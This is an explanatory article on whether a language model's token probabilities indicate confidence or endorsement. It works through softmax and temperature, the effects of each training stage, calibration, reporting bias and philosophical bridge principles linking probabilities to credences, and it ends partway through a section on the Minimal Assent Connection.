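# Does a high predicted probability show that a language model is confident or endorses a continuation?

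## What predicted probability, confidence and endorsement are

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots run on such models, and several companies that sell access to them let customers see the probabilities along with the words. Taken alone, a high probability is a forecast that a particular piece of text is likely to come next. To infer that the model is confident in what it has written, or agrees with it, a reader also needs facts about how developers trained the model and what the prompt asked for.

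Developers use predicted probabilities to decide which automated answers a human should check. Researchers have also used them to infer a model's political position, which is difficult when the model learned from writers who disagree with one another.

### From text to a number

Models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token in English. "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens. A model can therefore split its probability among several tokens that a person would consider the same answer, and a reader who checks only one of them will underestimate the answer's probability.

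The network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real number, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which makes every value positive and makes them all sum to 1. The software can first divide the logits by a setting called the temperature, τ:

p(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

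Here u_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work this through for the text "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words:

| Next token | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | 1.2 | .95 | .59 | .44 | .27 |
| the | 0.9 | .05 | .32 | .33 | .26 |
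| your | 0.1 | 0 | .07 | .15 | .24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | .02 | .08 | .23 |

The network is the same in every column. The same logits that give "all" a probability of .95 give it .27 at a higher temperature, which is a reason not to read .95 as near certainty. Temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so "all" comes first at every setting, but the size of its probability means little unless one knows the temperature.

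The software usually writes text by sampling. It picks a token at random, with each token's chance equal to its probability, then adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In the example, "all" is the most probable token, but sampling at a temperature of 1 picks it less than half the time.

A continuation is a string of tokens that could follow a given text. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given everything before it. In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of .44 and then gives "the" a probability of .77, so "all the" has a probability of .44 × .77, or about .34. Programmers mostly work with the natural logarithms of probabilities, called logprobs, because they can be added instead of multiplied (here, −0.82 and −0.26 add up to −1.08).

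The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it shrinks quickly as the sequence gets longer. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) take fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each and get about 0.000014 for the whole sequence, even though each word was likely. A tiny probability for a long answer is therefore no evidence that the model "doubts" the answer, and comparing the probabilities of a long answer and a short one mostly measures length. A common fix is to average the logprobs per token, which corrects for length, but the result is no longer the probability of the text.

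### How a model comes by its probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin describe how developers train a chatbot's model in stages. During pretraining, the model receives enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to give more probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model. Developers then train it further on instructions and questions paired with suitable responses. Finally, they train it with rewards. Usually people mark the better of two responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses of that kind more likely. The stages after pretraining are called post-training, and they change what the probabilities estimate.

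Shanahan, a philosopher and AI researcher at Imperial College London, points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that the term "large language model" strictly refers only to the function that maps text to next-token probabilities, though people also use it for the whole chatbot. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, make a related distinction in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In their account, a base model has learned to write many characters, or personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose words the user reads. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it distinguishes the system that computes the probabilities from the character whose words it predicts. People often miss this distinction when they talk about "what the model believes".

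### Credence, confidence and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which is something that is true or false however it is worded. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a simple rule linking credence to action, under which it is acceptable for that person to pay up to $80 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains. The link is loose, since someone who hates the anxiety of betting can be quite sure of rain and still refuse the bet.

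Credences in a set of rival possibilities ought to sum to 1, and so do token probabilities, which may be part of why the two are easy to confuse. But credences are assigned to propositions, and token probabilities to tokens. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical illustration in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" describe the same state of a patient. One prompt might give the phrases probabilities of .45 and .15, while another prompt with the same information, worded differently, might give them .20 and .40. The more probable phrase changes, but the total for "this patient is urgent" is .60 both times, and a doctor's credence should not change. Even the .60 is a fact about language. In Dixon's illustration, checking such totals against a reference model on other cases converts it into a probability of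 .51 that the patient is in the urgent state. A rule that converts token probabilities into credences in propositions is a bridge principle, and it has to be supplied separately from the model.

Strictly, confidence is a degree of belief that one's own answer is correct. Machine-learning papers often use the word in a less demanding sense. For example, *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) defines an output's confidence as the probability that the model assigned to it, so the model is confident by definition whenever that probability is high. This definition is fine as long as nobody then reads "confident" in its everyday sense.

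Researchers have three main ways to look for confidence in the everyday sense, which Keeling and Street illustrate with the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher did and read the percentage it gives, called its stated probability. They can ask a hundred times who directed the film and count how often the model answers "David Fincher". Or they can ask the model whether the claim that Fincher directed it is "True" or "False" and look up the token probability of "True". Philosophers dispute whether any of these methods measures a credence, and whether models have credences at all.

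A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so no single answer can show it. It also does not require belief. Keeling and Street cite an observation by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. Calibration also depends on what is being predicted. A model could be perfectly calibrated about which token comes next in web text, and its probabilities would then reflect the errors and omissions in that text.

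### Endorsement

To endorse a statement is to stand behind it as one's own view. People often say things without endorsing them. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assertion and Belief* that this is odd because a speaker who asserts something vouches for believing it. It isn't odd for a pupil to read "It is raining" off a worksheet at her teacher's request and add that she doesn't believe it, because reading aloud commits her only to those words being on the page.

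The sociologist Erving Goffman divided "the speaker" into several roles that are useful here. Goodwin (2007), in *Interactive Footing*, applies them to a recorded dinner-table story. Ann tells friends how her husband Don, visiting a couple's new house, asked whether they had picked the wallpaper or been forced to accept it. Ann speaks the words, so she is what Goffman called the animator. Don composed them, so he is their author, and he is also their principal, the person responsible for them. Ann laughs as she quotes him, so her listeners hear Don's remark and her judgment of it at the same time.

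To endorse a statement is to speak as its principal, the one whose position the words express. A system that prints text uncontroversially animates it, meaning that it produces the words. The principal might be a character in a story, a politician whose speech the text quotes, or perhaps the Assistant. A token probability is assigned to the words and does not separately indicate who their principal is.

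Language models do distinguish between asserting a sentence and reading it aloud when they judge other people's speech. Zheng and colleagues asked twelve models whether sentences like Moore's made sense. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the speaker, Robin, was reading aloud instead of asserting. With it off, acceptance rose by 40 points. This is evidence about how models judge another speaker, but it doesn't show which role, if any, a model has in its own output.

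### Three claims from one number

Take a mystery story that has reached this point: the countess stirs arsenic into the decanter, fills her guest's glass and smiles. "Drink up," she says. "The wine is perfectly". Suppose a base model gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 as the next word. (The figure is invented, but the word is surely a good guess.)

The 0.9 means that the model predicts "safe" is likely to come next, which is a good forecast if poisoners in fiction do talk this way. It doesn't show that the sentence is true, and here the sentence is false because the wine is full of arsenic. Nor does it show that the model endorses the sentence, which even the countess doesn't believe. "Safe" is likely partly because the wine is poisoned, since a poisoner has a reason to call her wine safe. A model that predicted only true sentences would therefore predict this story less accurately.

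If we give a chatbot the same facts and ask whether the guest should drink, "No" should get most of the probability. The story is the same, and the underlying model may be too, but the task now has a right answer, and a high probability has some chance of indicating it. So what a high probability means depends heavily on the prompt.

The same distinction applies to more innocent text. Shanahan compares three prompts in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). A model will continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", which is correct because of the real Moon landing. It will continue a line about Frodo Baggins returning home with "the Shire", which is correct only in Tolkien's invented world. It will continue "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", where there is little to be correct about except the wording of a nursery rhyme. In all three cases, the model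 predicts what text is likely to follow. Shanahan concludes that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

The problem affects plain description as well as fiction and verse, because people don't mention things in proportion to how common they are. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green. Most people would say bananas are yellow if asked, and so have little reason to mention the colour in writing.

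### How common the reading is

Companies that supply token probabilities encourage people to read them as confidence. In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a post on Google's blog for developers, Dong (2025) writes, "Logprobs give you a direct measure of the model's confidence," and advises accepting a classification automatically once its probability passes a threshold such as 90%. *Likelihood*, a documentation page from Cohere, another AI company, is more specific about what the model is confident of. It says that when a token scores high, the model "was confident that it would be used". In its example, "I like to bake cookies", the word "cookies" has a logprob of about −3.5, against −14 for "chairs". A logprob of −3.5 is a probability of only 3%, but Cohere still calls it quite high, since "brownies" or "cake" would have done as well. The low probability reflects these alternatives rather than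 doubt about "cookies".

Research papers also describe predicted probability as certainty or confidence. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, states, "A higher probability indicates greater certainty in the correctness of that token." This wording has some justification in translation, where words can be right or wrong, and the study uses the measure because it had already done well at finding errors in the same dataset. The wording is less justified in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which averages logprobs over all the ordinary tokens an AI agent writes "to quantify the model's token-level confidence". That average gives every "of" and "the" as much weight as a word that carries the agent's conclusion.

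OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, tells developers that log probabilities let them "gauge the model's confidence in its output", but its own examples show the limits of this. In one, a model judges whether a short article on the mathematician Ada Lovelace contains enough information to answer various questions. For two questions that the guide classes as only partly covered, the model returns "False" with a probability of 99.14% for one and "True" with 99.59% for the other. The guide comments that the figure measures "certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct". In another example, a model continues the sentence "My least favorite TV show is Breaking Bad" and gives "because" a probability of 96.61%. That is a sensible forecast of how people continue after such a remark, but "because" is neither true nor false, and the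 model has not taken a view on the show.

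## What each stage of training makes the probability estimate

A token probability estimates whatever the model was scored on in training, and developers change the scoring from one stage to the next. In pretraining, the loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Pretraining adjusts the model to make the average of these losses, called the cross-entropy loss, as low as possible.

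### Why a base model's probabilities approach frequencies

Suppose the words "The soup was" occur 100 times in the training text, with "hot" after them 70 times and "cold" 30 times. (The numbers are invented.) If the model gives "hot" a probability of p and "cold" the rest, its average loss over the hundred cases is

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is zero where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which means p = 0.7. The loss is therefore lowest, at 0.611, when the model's probability for "hot" matches how often "hot" occurs. If the model gives "hot" 0.9, the loss rises to 0.765, because each of the 30 "colds" now adds a lot to it. At 0.5, the loss is 0.693.

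The same holds for any number of tokens. Write q_i for the frequency of token i after some context and p_i for the model's probability. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

−Σ q_i ln p_i = −Σ q_i ln q_i + Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

The first part is the entropy of the text, which measures how varied its continuations are, and no model can change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the text's frequencies and the model's probabilities, which equals −Σ q_i ln(p_i / q_i). Since ln z is never more than z − 1, the sum Σ q_i ln(p_i / q_i) is at most Σ p_i − Σ q_i, which is zero, so the divergence can't be negative. It is zero only when every p_i equals q_i. For the soup, the entropy is 0.611 and the divergence for the model at 0.9 is 0.154. Training can remove only the divergence.

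Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply the same split to whole sequences in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. The split carries over because a sequence's logprob is the sum of its tokens' logprobs, so a model that matches the frequency of every token also matches the frequency of every continuation. The derivation doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If all 70 writers who called the soup hot were wrong, the best probability for "hot" would still be 0.7.

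Most contexts longer than a sentence or two occur only once in the training data, so a model would minimise its loss by giving a probability of 1 to whatever followed each one. But a model can't memorise trillions of tokens, so it has to apply what it learned from similar passages. Its probabilities are therefore fallible estimates of how such text continues.

Developers next train the model on sample responses, using the same loss on different text. According to Huang and colleagues, the model now fits how often each response follows its prompt in the developers' collection. Wagner and Abend point out that this collection is meant to contain only helpful responses, so its frequencies may not match those of the web. After this stage, a high probability is a prediction that a sample response would contain the continuation.

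### Two reasons for a spread-out probability

A model might give "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4 after "She ordered a cup of". In a text about an obscure mountain, it might also give "Anna" 0.6 and "Maria" 0.4 after "The first woman to climb the mountain was". People in stories order both drinks, and 0.6 may be exactly how often they order tea. But only one woman was the first to climb the mountain, and every writer who knows about her writes "Anna". The model splits its probability between the names because its training text had too little about the mountain for it to learn this.

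In terms of the split above, the two cases are opposites. The average loss on the drinks is 0.673, and all of it is entropy, so more training text would not reduce it. The loss on the mountaineer is 0.511, and all of it is divergence, which more text about the mountain could remove. The pair of probabilities is the same in both cases, though, and someone who sees only 0.6 and 0.4 can't tell whether writers vary or the model lacks information. (Authors who disagree about politics spread the probability for the same reason as the tea drinkers.)

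### Three correct probabilities for one coin

In a paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Wagner and Abend distinguish three things that people want from a model's probabilities. Distribution estimation means matching how often each continuation occurs in text. Response prediction means giving the best single answer to a prompt. An event probability is the chance that something happens in the world.

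Their example is a biased coin that lands heads more than half the time. They leave the numbers open, so let it land heads 60% of the time, and let people who write about its tosses put "heads" 75% of the time, perhaps because they like the word. (Models do have some such leaning. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that they tend towards heads even when the prompt describes a fair coin.)

| Task | Prompt | Best probability for "heads" |
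| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution estimation | "She tossed the coin and it landed on" | 0.75 |
| Response prediction | "Guess how the next toss will land." | 1 |
| Event probability | "How likely is heads?" | 0.6, written out in the answer |

The middle row has a 1 because the ideal guesser always picks heads. A guesser who picks heads with probability g is right with probability 0.6g + 0.4(1 − g), or 0.4 + 0.2g. Picking heads 60% of the time, to match the coin, gives a 52% chance of being right, while always picking heads gives 60%, the highest possible. The ideal guesser's token probability for "heads" is therefore 1, even though its chance of being right is 0.6.

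Small changes to the prompt move a case from one row to another. If the text states that a witness saw the toss and always reports what she saw, the best probability for "heads" as the next word becomes 0.6. According to Wagner and Abend, the text matches the world in this way if the imagined writer's beliefs are correct and the writer names each outcome at a rate equal to its probability. A guesser who wants to be right breaks the second condition even with perfect beliefs about the coin.

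The same thing happens with grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "is" and "are" roughly the probabilities they have in text. If the prompt instead quotes that phrase and asks which word is most likely to follow, the model should put nearly all the probability on the more common one. Wagner and Abend criticise earlier researchers for assuming that a perfect model would give the same probabilities in both cases, and for treating the gap they measured as a defect.

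Wagner and Abend apply this to confidence with the example of two models asked when a man named Mark Bils was born. One answers "March 22, 1958". The other gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If both models aim for accuracy and neither has a better candidate, both should give this date every time, so there is no reason to expect the second model's doubt to lower the probability of the date. Wagner and Abend conclude that many reports of "overconfident" chatbots rest on a category error, because nobody should have expected these probabilities to match the chance of being correct.

 

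That conclusion is too sweeping, because a model scored with cross-entropy does best by giving each answer its chance of being correct. Suppose it trains on quiz questions with the true answers attached, and for some kind of question the best it can do is narrow the answer to 80% A and 20% B. As in the soup calculation, its loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.8. Scoring that only counts right answers pushes that probability towards 1. Modern chatbots are trained with both kinds of scoring, so whether their probabilities match their accuracy has to be measured.

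### From what people write to what is true

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. It explains the green bananas that Wagner and Abend mention. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 bananas are yellow and 50 are green. Writers mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones, since everybody expects it, and of 60% of the green ones. That makes 19 mentions of yellow and 30 of green. A base model that fits this text perfectly will give "green" a probability of 0.61, although only 5% of the bananas are green.

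More text of the same kind would not help, because the model already fits the text. Dividing each count by its rate of mention recovers the 950 and the 50. This correction is a simple bridge principle, but it requires the rates of mention, which nobody knows for most subjects.

People disagree about the answer to "Is Earth flat or round?" Wagner and Abend take rough figures from a 2022 survey of American adults and imagine a model that answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. Its answers reproduce the range of opinion, but each user sees only one, and one user in ten is told without qualification that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend prefer a model that always responds that most people believe the Earth is round, that science supports them, and that a minority disagrees. This response has a probability of 1 and still describes the disagreement.

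They also object that a share of opinion is not a probability of being right. A model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't give a flat Earth a 10% probability just because 10% of people believe in it. The share can also be too low. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, so a model that copies the 60% split will give the majority's answer too low a probability. This calculation fails if people share the same mistake, and their agreement is then much weaker evidence.

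Wagner and Abend propose asking the model to state a probability. Even a model trained to be accurate can then answer "60%" about the coin, because that is the accurate answer. They admit that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, that a short answer can't describe a complicated distribution, and that listing the options is impractical for something as long as a story. They think better training could overcome these limits, whereas even in a better model, the token probability of "heads" would still measure something other than the coin's chance of landing heads.

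That is a good argument about what to ask for, but it doesn't make the reply trustworthy. "60%" is also a string of tokens, and a model could write it because people often write "60%" in similar contexts.

### What reward training aims at

Reward training has no fixed text to match. Instead, a scoring rule gives a reward to each response that the model writes. The rule may be a program that checks answers to mathematics problems, or a second network that has learned which responses people prefer. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. With r for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty, the aim is to find the probabilities p that maximise

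average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that exactly one distribution does this:

p(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so r − β ln(p/p_ref) must be the same for every response. Solving for p gives the formula.

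For example, a prompt might have two possible responses, A and B, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. B earns a higher reward, which makes exp(r/β) three times as large for B as for A in this example. The relative weights are then 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, and dividing each by their sum, 1.2, gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Training raised B's probability, but A is still three times as probable. The factor would have to be more than 9 for B to become more probable than A.

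Raw probability is the wrong measure of approval here, because it is higher for A even though B has the higher reward. The logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities ranks the two correctly. It is ln(0.75/0.9), or −0.18, for A and ln(0.25/0.1), or 0.92, for B. The difference is 1.10, or ln 3, which is the effect of the reward. In general, β times the difference between two log-ratios equals the difference in reward, provided that both responses answer the same prompt (Z varies between prompts) and that training has reached the optimum. Calculating the log-ratios also requires access to the reference model, which users of a commercial chatbot normally lack.

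Training on rewards can leave much of the base model's distribution in place. In Dymetman's example, correct responses earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones earn 0. The base model gives five responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. As β shrinks towards zero, the ideal probabilities approach 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. The second response ends up more than twice as probable as the first, though both earned the same reward. That difference comes entirely from the base model, and so reflects how often people write such responses.

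### What the log-ratio picks up

A positive gap in log-ratio shows that training favoured one response over another, but anything that affected the reward can be the reason. If raters like long answers, polite openings or neat lists, those features will raise the ratio. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) cites earlier work on a "typicality bias", people's tendency to choose responses that sound familiar. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on people's choices between responses, without a separate reward network, so the bias passes into the model and familiar-sounding responses can gain probability.

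Training can also exaggerate raters' preferences. If 60% of raters prefer one of two responses, the model may give it far more than 60% of the pair's total probability. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this "preference collapse" in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions and damages calibration there.

Some researchers use β ln(p/p_ref) directly as a reward score, and a language model used this way is called an implicit reward model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of a response. Both kinds started from the same six language models and trained on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The explicit models usually ranked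 paraphrased or translated test responses more accurately, but the implicit models did as well or better on two new subjects, mathematics and programming.

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to the tokens themselves. Raising the log-ratio of one response may not raise that of a paraphrase, and may even lower it. This counts against reading the ratio as endorsement, since a person who endorses a claim will normally endorse a fair paraphrase of it.

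The log-ratio did better in their other experiment. They trained a small model on routes through networks of points, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. On new examples, the log-ratio ranked correct routes above incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, but when the model had to write routes itself, it produced no correct ones. These results are compatible because a response whose probability rises from one in a billion to three in a billion has the same log-ratio as one whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The log-ratio can therefore separate right from wrong among responses that the model will almost never write.

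### How real networks depart from the ideal

Reward training tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens. To isolate this effect, Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, applied reward training alone to a model with 2.8 billion parameters that had already trained on sample responses. The entropy of the model's first token, measured across many prompts, fell steadily with each pass through the data. Tomihari calls this an increase in "confidence", which here means only that the probabilities became more concentrated.

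Part of Tomihari's explanation is that the model trains on its own responses. Tokens that are already probable appear more often, so they have more chances to be rewarded. The model's internal representations of different texts also resemble one another, so reinforcing a token in one context tends to raise its probability in others, even where it was never rewarded.

Training can concentrate probability on some responses by chance alone. Huang and colleagues analyse a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples with the same, uninformative reward for every response. Suppose two responses each start with probability 0.5, and a random step raises one to 0.6 and lowers the other to 0.4, with each equally likely to rise. The average probability of each response is still 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 whichever one rises. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a condition on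 the shape of the entropy function, the expected entropy falls with every such step. After many steps, one response could have a much higher probability and log-ratio than the other, even though both received the same reward.

Some of the concentration comes from the target itself. With β at 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies a response's relative weight by e^10, or about 22,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that common settings, including a weak penalty, tend to specify concentrated targets. Some developers omit the penalty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives a proof in which the best solution then puts all the probability on a single correct response. Dymetman's analysis shows that this is only one of infinitely many best solutions, because any division of the probability among correct responses earns the full reward. Without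 the penalty, the theory no longer specifies a single target, and the log-ratio loses its exact link to the reward.

Even with a penalty, a real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and the best-scoring distribution it can represent may be very different. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates for the same five responses. One stays close to the ideal 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 but puts 7% of its probability on incorrect responses. The other puts 88% on the third response and only 2% on incorrect ones. When β is small enough, the second candidate scores higher. If these were the only two candidates, training would then give a probability of 0.88 to a response whose ideal probability is 0.36.

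Training on sample responses may narrow a model more than reward training does. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, converted entropy into an effective number of choices for the next token and tracked it across one set of models as they wrote stories. Training on sample responses cut the number from 4.05 to 2.35, and reward training then cut it only to 2.17. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much the meaning of repeated answers varied in Olmo 3, a family of openly released models. Training on sample responses from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety. The version that went on to train on a broader collection had 38% less variety than the base model at the same stage. In both versions, reward training changed the figure by at most 5 percentage points.

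The cross-entropy derivation explains the direction of that difference, since a narrower collection of sample responses gives the model a narrower distribution to match. It doesn't give the size, which the researchers could find only by sampling answers from the finished models.

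## Philosophical arguments over reading belief from token probabilities

Anyone who treats a model's probability for "Yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" as its credence that Fincher directed the film relies on a bridge principle, usually without stating it. Keeling and Street of Google Research state three candidate principles and reject them all.

Keeling and Street's criticism matters only if researchers mean it literally when they call a model confident. They consider two other things the word could mean. "Confident" might mean only that a token has a high probability, but researchers also call models confident about things other than the next token, such as whether an argument is valid. Or it might mean that the model can supply well-calibrated numbers, whatever goes on inside it. But Keeling and Street quote researchers who want models to be honest about their own uncertainty,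 and a model that gets calibrated numbers by imitation isn't being honest. Keeling and Street conclude that researchers generally mean the word literally. That seems right for the research they quote, but a company that uses probabilities to decide which answers a human should check needs only calibration, whether or not the model has beliefs.

### Three bridge principles for one question

Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the first token of its reply (the numbers are invented):

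| First token of the reply | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| "Yes" | .50 |
| "yes", "sure", "absolutely" | .22 |
| "No" | .06 |
| "no", "never" | .02 |
| "probably", "perhaps", "unsure" | .15 |
| "triangle", "Basingstoke" and other stray tokens | .05 |

The simple bridge principle equates the model's credence in a proposition X with the probability of "Yes" after a question that asks whether X is true:

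cr(X) = p("Yes" | question) = .50

Someone with no idea who directed the film might have a credence of .50. Yet this model assigns another .22 to other words for yes, and only .08 to words for no. The simple principle gives no reason to favour one affirmative word over the others, and the credence it yields will tend to be lower when there are more ways to agree.

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in multiple-choice tests, where strings that express the same idea compete for probability. One of their questions asks what a man should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, and very little on "whirlpool bath" because the phrase is rare. When asked for the most populous nation in North America,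 OpenAI's GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.".

One correction is to divide each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". In an invented case, the question raises the probability of "whirlpool bath", the right answer, from .0001 to .01 and that of "puddle" from .002 to .02. "Puddle" is still more probable, but "whirlpool bath" has the higher corrected score, 100 against 10. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. On the easier part of another science test, ARC, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. The corrected score measures how strongly the question favours an answer. Even where it improves accuracy, it can't be a credence, because it can be far greater than 1.

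*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that competition between strings can't always change a model's choice. If "whirlpool bath" has .55 and "puddle" has .35, only .10 is left for every other string. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined total with "puddle" would be .45, still less than "whirlpool bath". Listing the options in the prompt and adding worked examples leaves less probability for other strings. For models trained to follow instructions and given two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of answers on each of three tests. But listing the options substantially lowered the accuracy of some base models, so a model can put nearly all its probability on the permitted answers and choose less accurately among them.

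The additive bridge principle deals with synonyms by adding up every affirmative token:

cr(X) = Σ p(t | question), over all t that mean yes, = .50 + .22 = .72

The same sum for denials gives .08. A credence in X and a credence in its denial should total 1, but these total .80. The model assigns part of the missing .20 to tokens such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke", Keeling and Street's examples of irrelevant replies. Probability on "triangle" lowers the model's supposed credence that Fincher directed the film, although it is not evidence that somebody else did.

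So the normalised bridge principle counts only the words for yes and no:

cr(X) = yes total / (yes total + no total) = .72 / (.72 + .08) = .90

The case for leaving out "triangle" is that it expresses no attitude to the proposition, but the formula also leaves out "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which do express one. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to include them, because a 12% probability of the word "probably" involves both the probability of the word and the degree of belief that the word expresses. One could count "probably" as a credence of .75 and average over all replies. A model that always answers "probably" would then get the same score, .75, as one that answers "Yes" three times out of four and "No" otherwise, even though the first consistently expresses a moderate opinion and the second flatly asserts or denies the proposition each time.

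Keeling and Street's objection shows that the formula is not exactly right, but the error is large only when hedges have a large share of the probability. In the example, setting the stray tokens aside leaves .95. Counting every hedge as a full denial gives a credence of .72/.95, or .76, and counting every hedge as a full affirmation gives .87/.95, or .92. The credence favours Fincher either way.

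Their remaining objection applies to all three formulas. A model may give different probabilities when the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", which asks about the same proposition. If the normalised figure is .90 for one wording and .80 for the other, the principle doesn't determine which is the credence. Averaging over wordings would require a list of them, a weight for each, and some reason to think that the average tracks a belief. Longer replies make the problem worse, since there are infinitely many ways to say yes in a sentence.

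### Whether there is a credence to find

Keeling and Street understand a credence as a real mental state that helps cause behaviour, in models as in people. They think it is plausible but unproven that models have such states. The best argument they consider is that credences would explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated building using typed commands and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But the statistical patterns of language might also explain this.

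Evidence from models' internal activity is also inconclusive. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program that reads this activity, to tell true sentences from false ones more often than chance, which shows that the activity contains information about truth. But Keeling and Street point out that a probe would succeed just as well if the activity encoded desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions. And a state that did work like belief might be all-or-nothing, with no degrees of confidence to measure.

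They also conclude that even if models have credences, current methods may fail to detect them. When a model states "75%", the software has drawn that number at random from several possible ones. Repeating the question many times gives a distribution of answers, but its shape depends on settings the user chooses. In top-p sampling, for example, the software draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold p. With p near 0, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so a user can make it look certain without changing the network.

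Temperature affects the normalised formula too. If "Yes" and "No" are the only words that count, the formula reduces to

cr(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_Yes − u_No) / τ))

A credence estimated at .90 with a temperature of 1 would be estimated at .75 with a temperature of 2 and .99 with a temperature of 0.5. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from the whole vocabulary. This removes the distortion, but they still find no positive reason to think that the resulting frequencies would reflect a credence.

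### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a formula of exactly the kind that Keeling and Street reject. They call it the Minimal Assent Connection. They put the question "Is it the case that p?" to a model and add up the probabilities of every reply that assents, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more". This gives the assent total, as(p). The replies that dissent give ds(p), and the model's credence is

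cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

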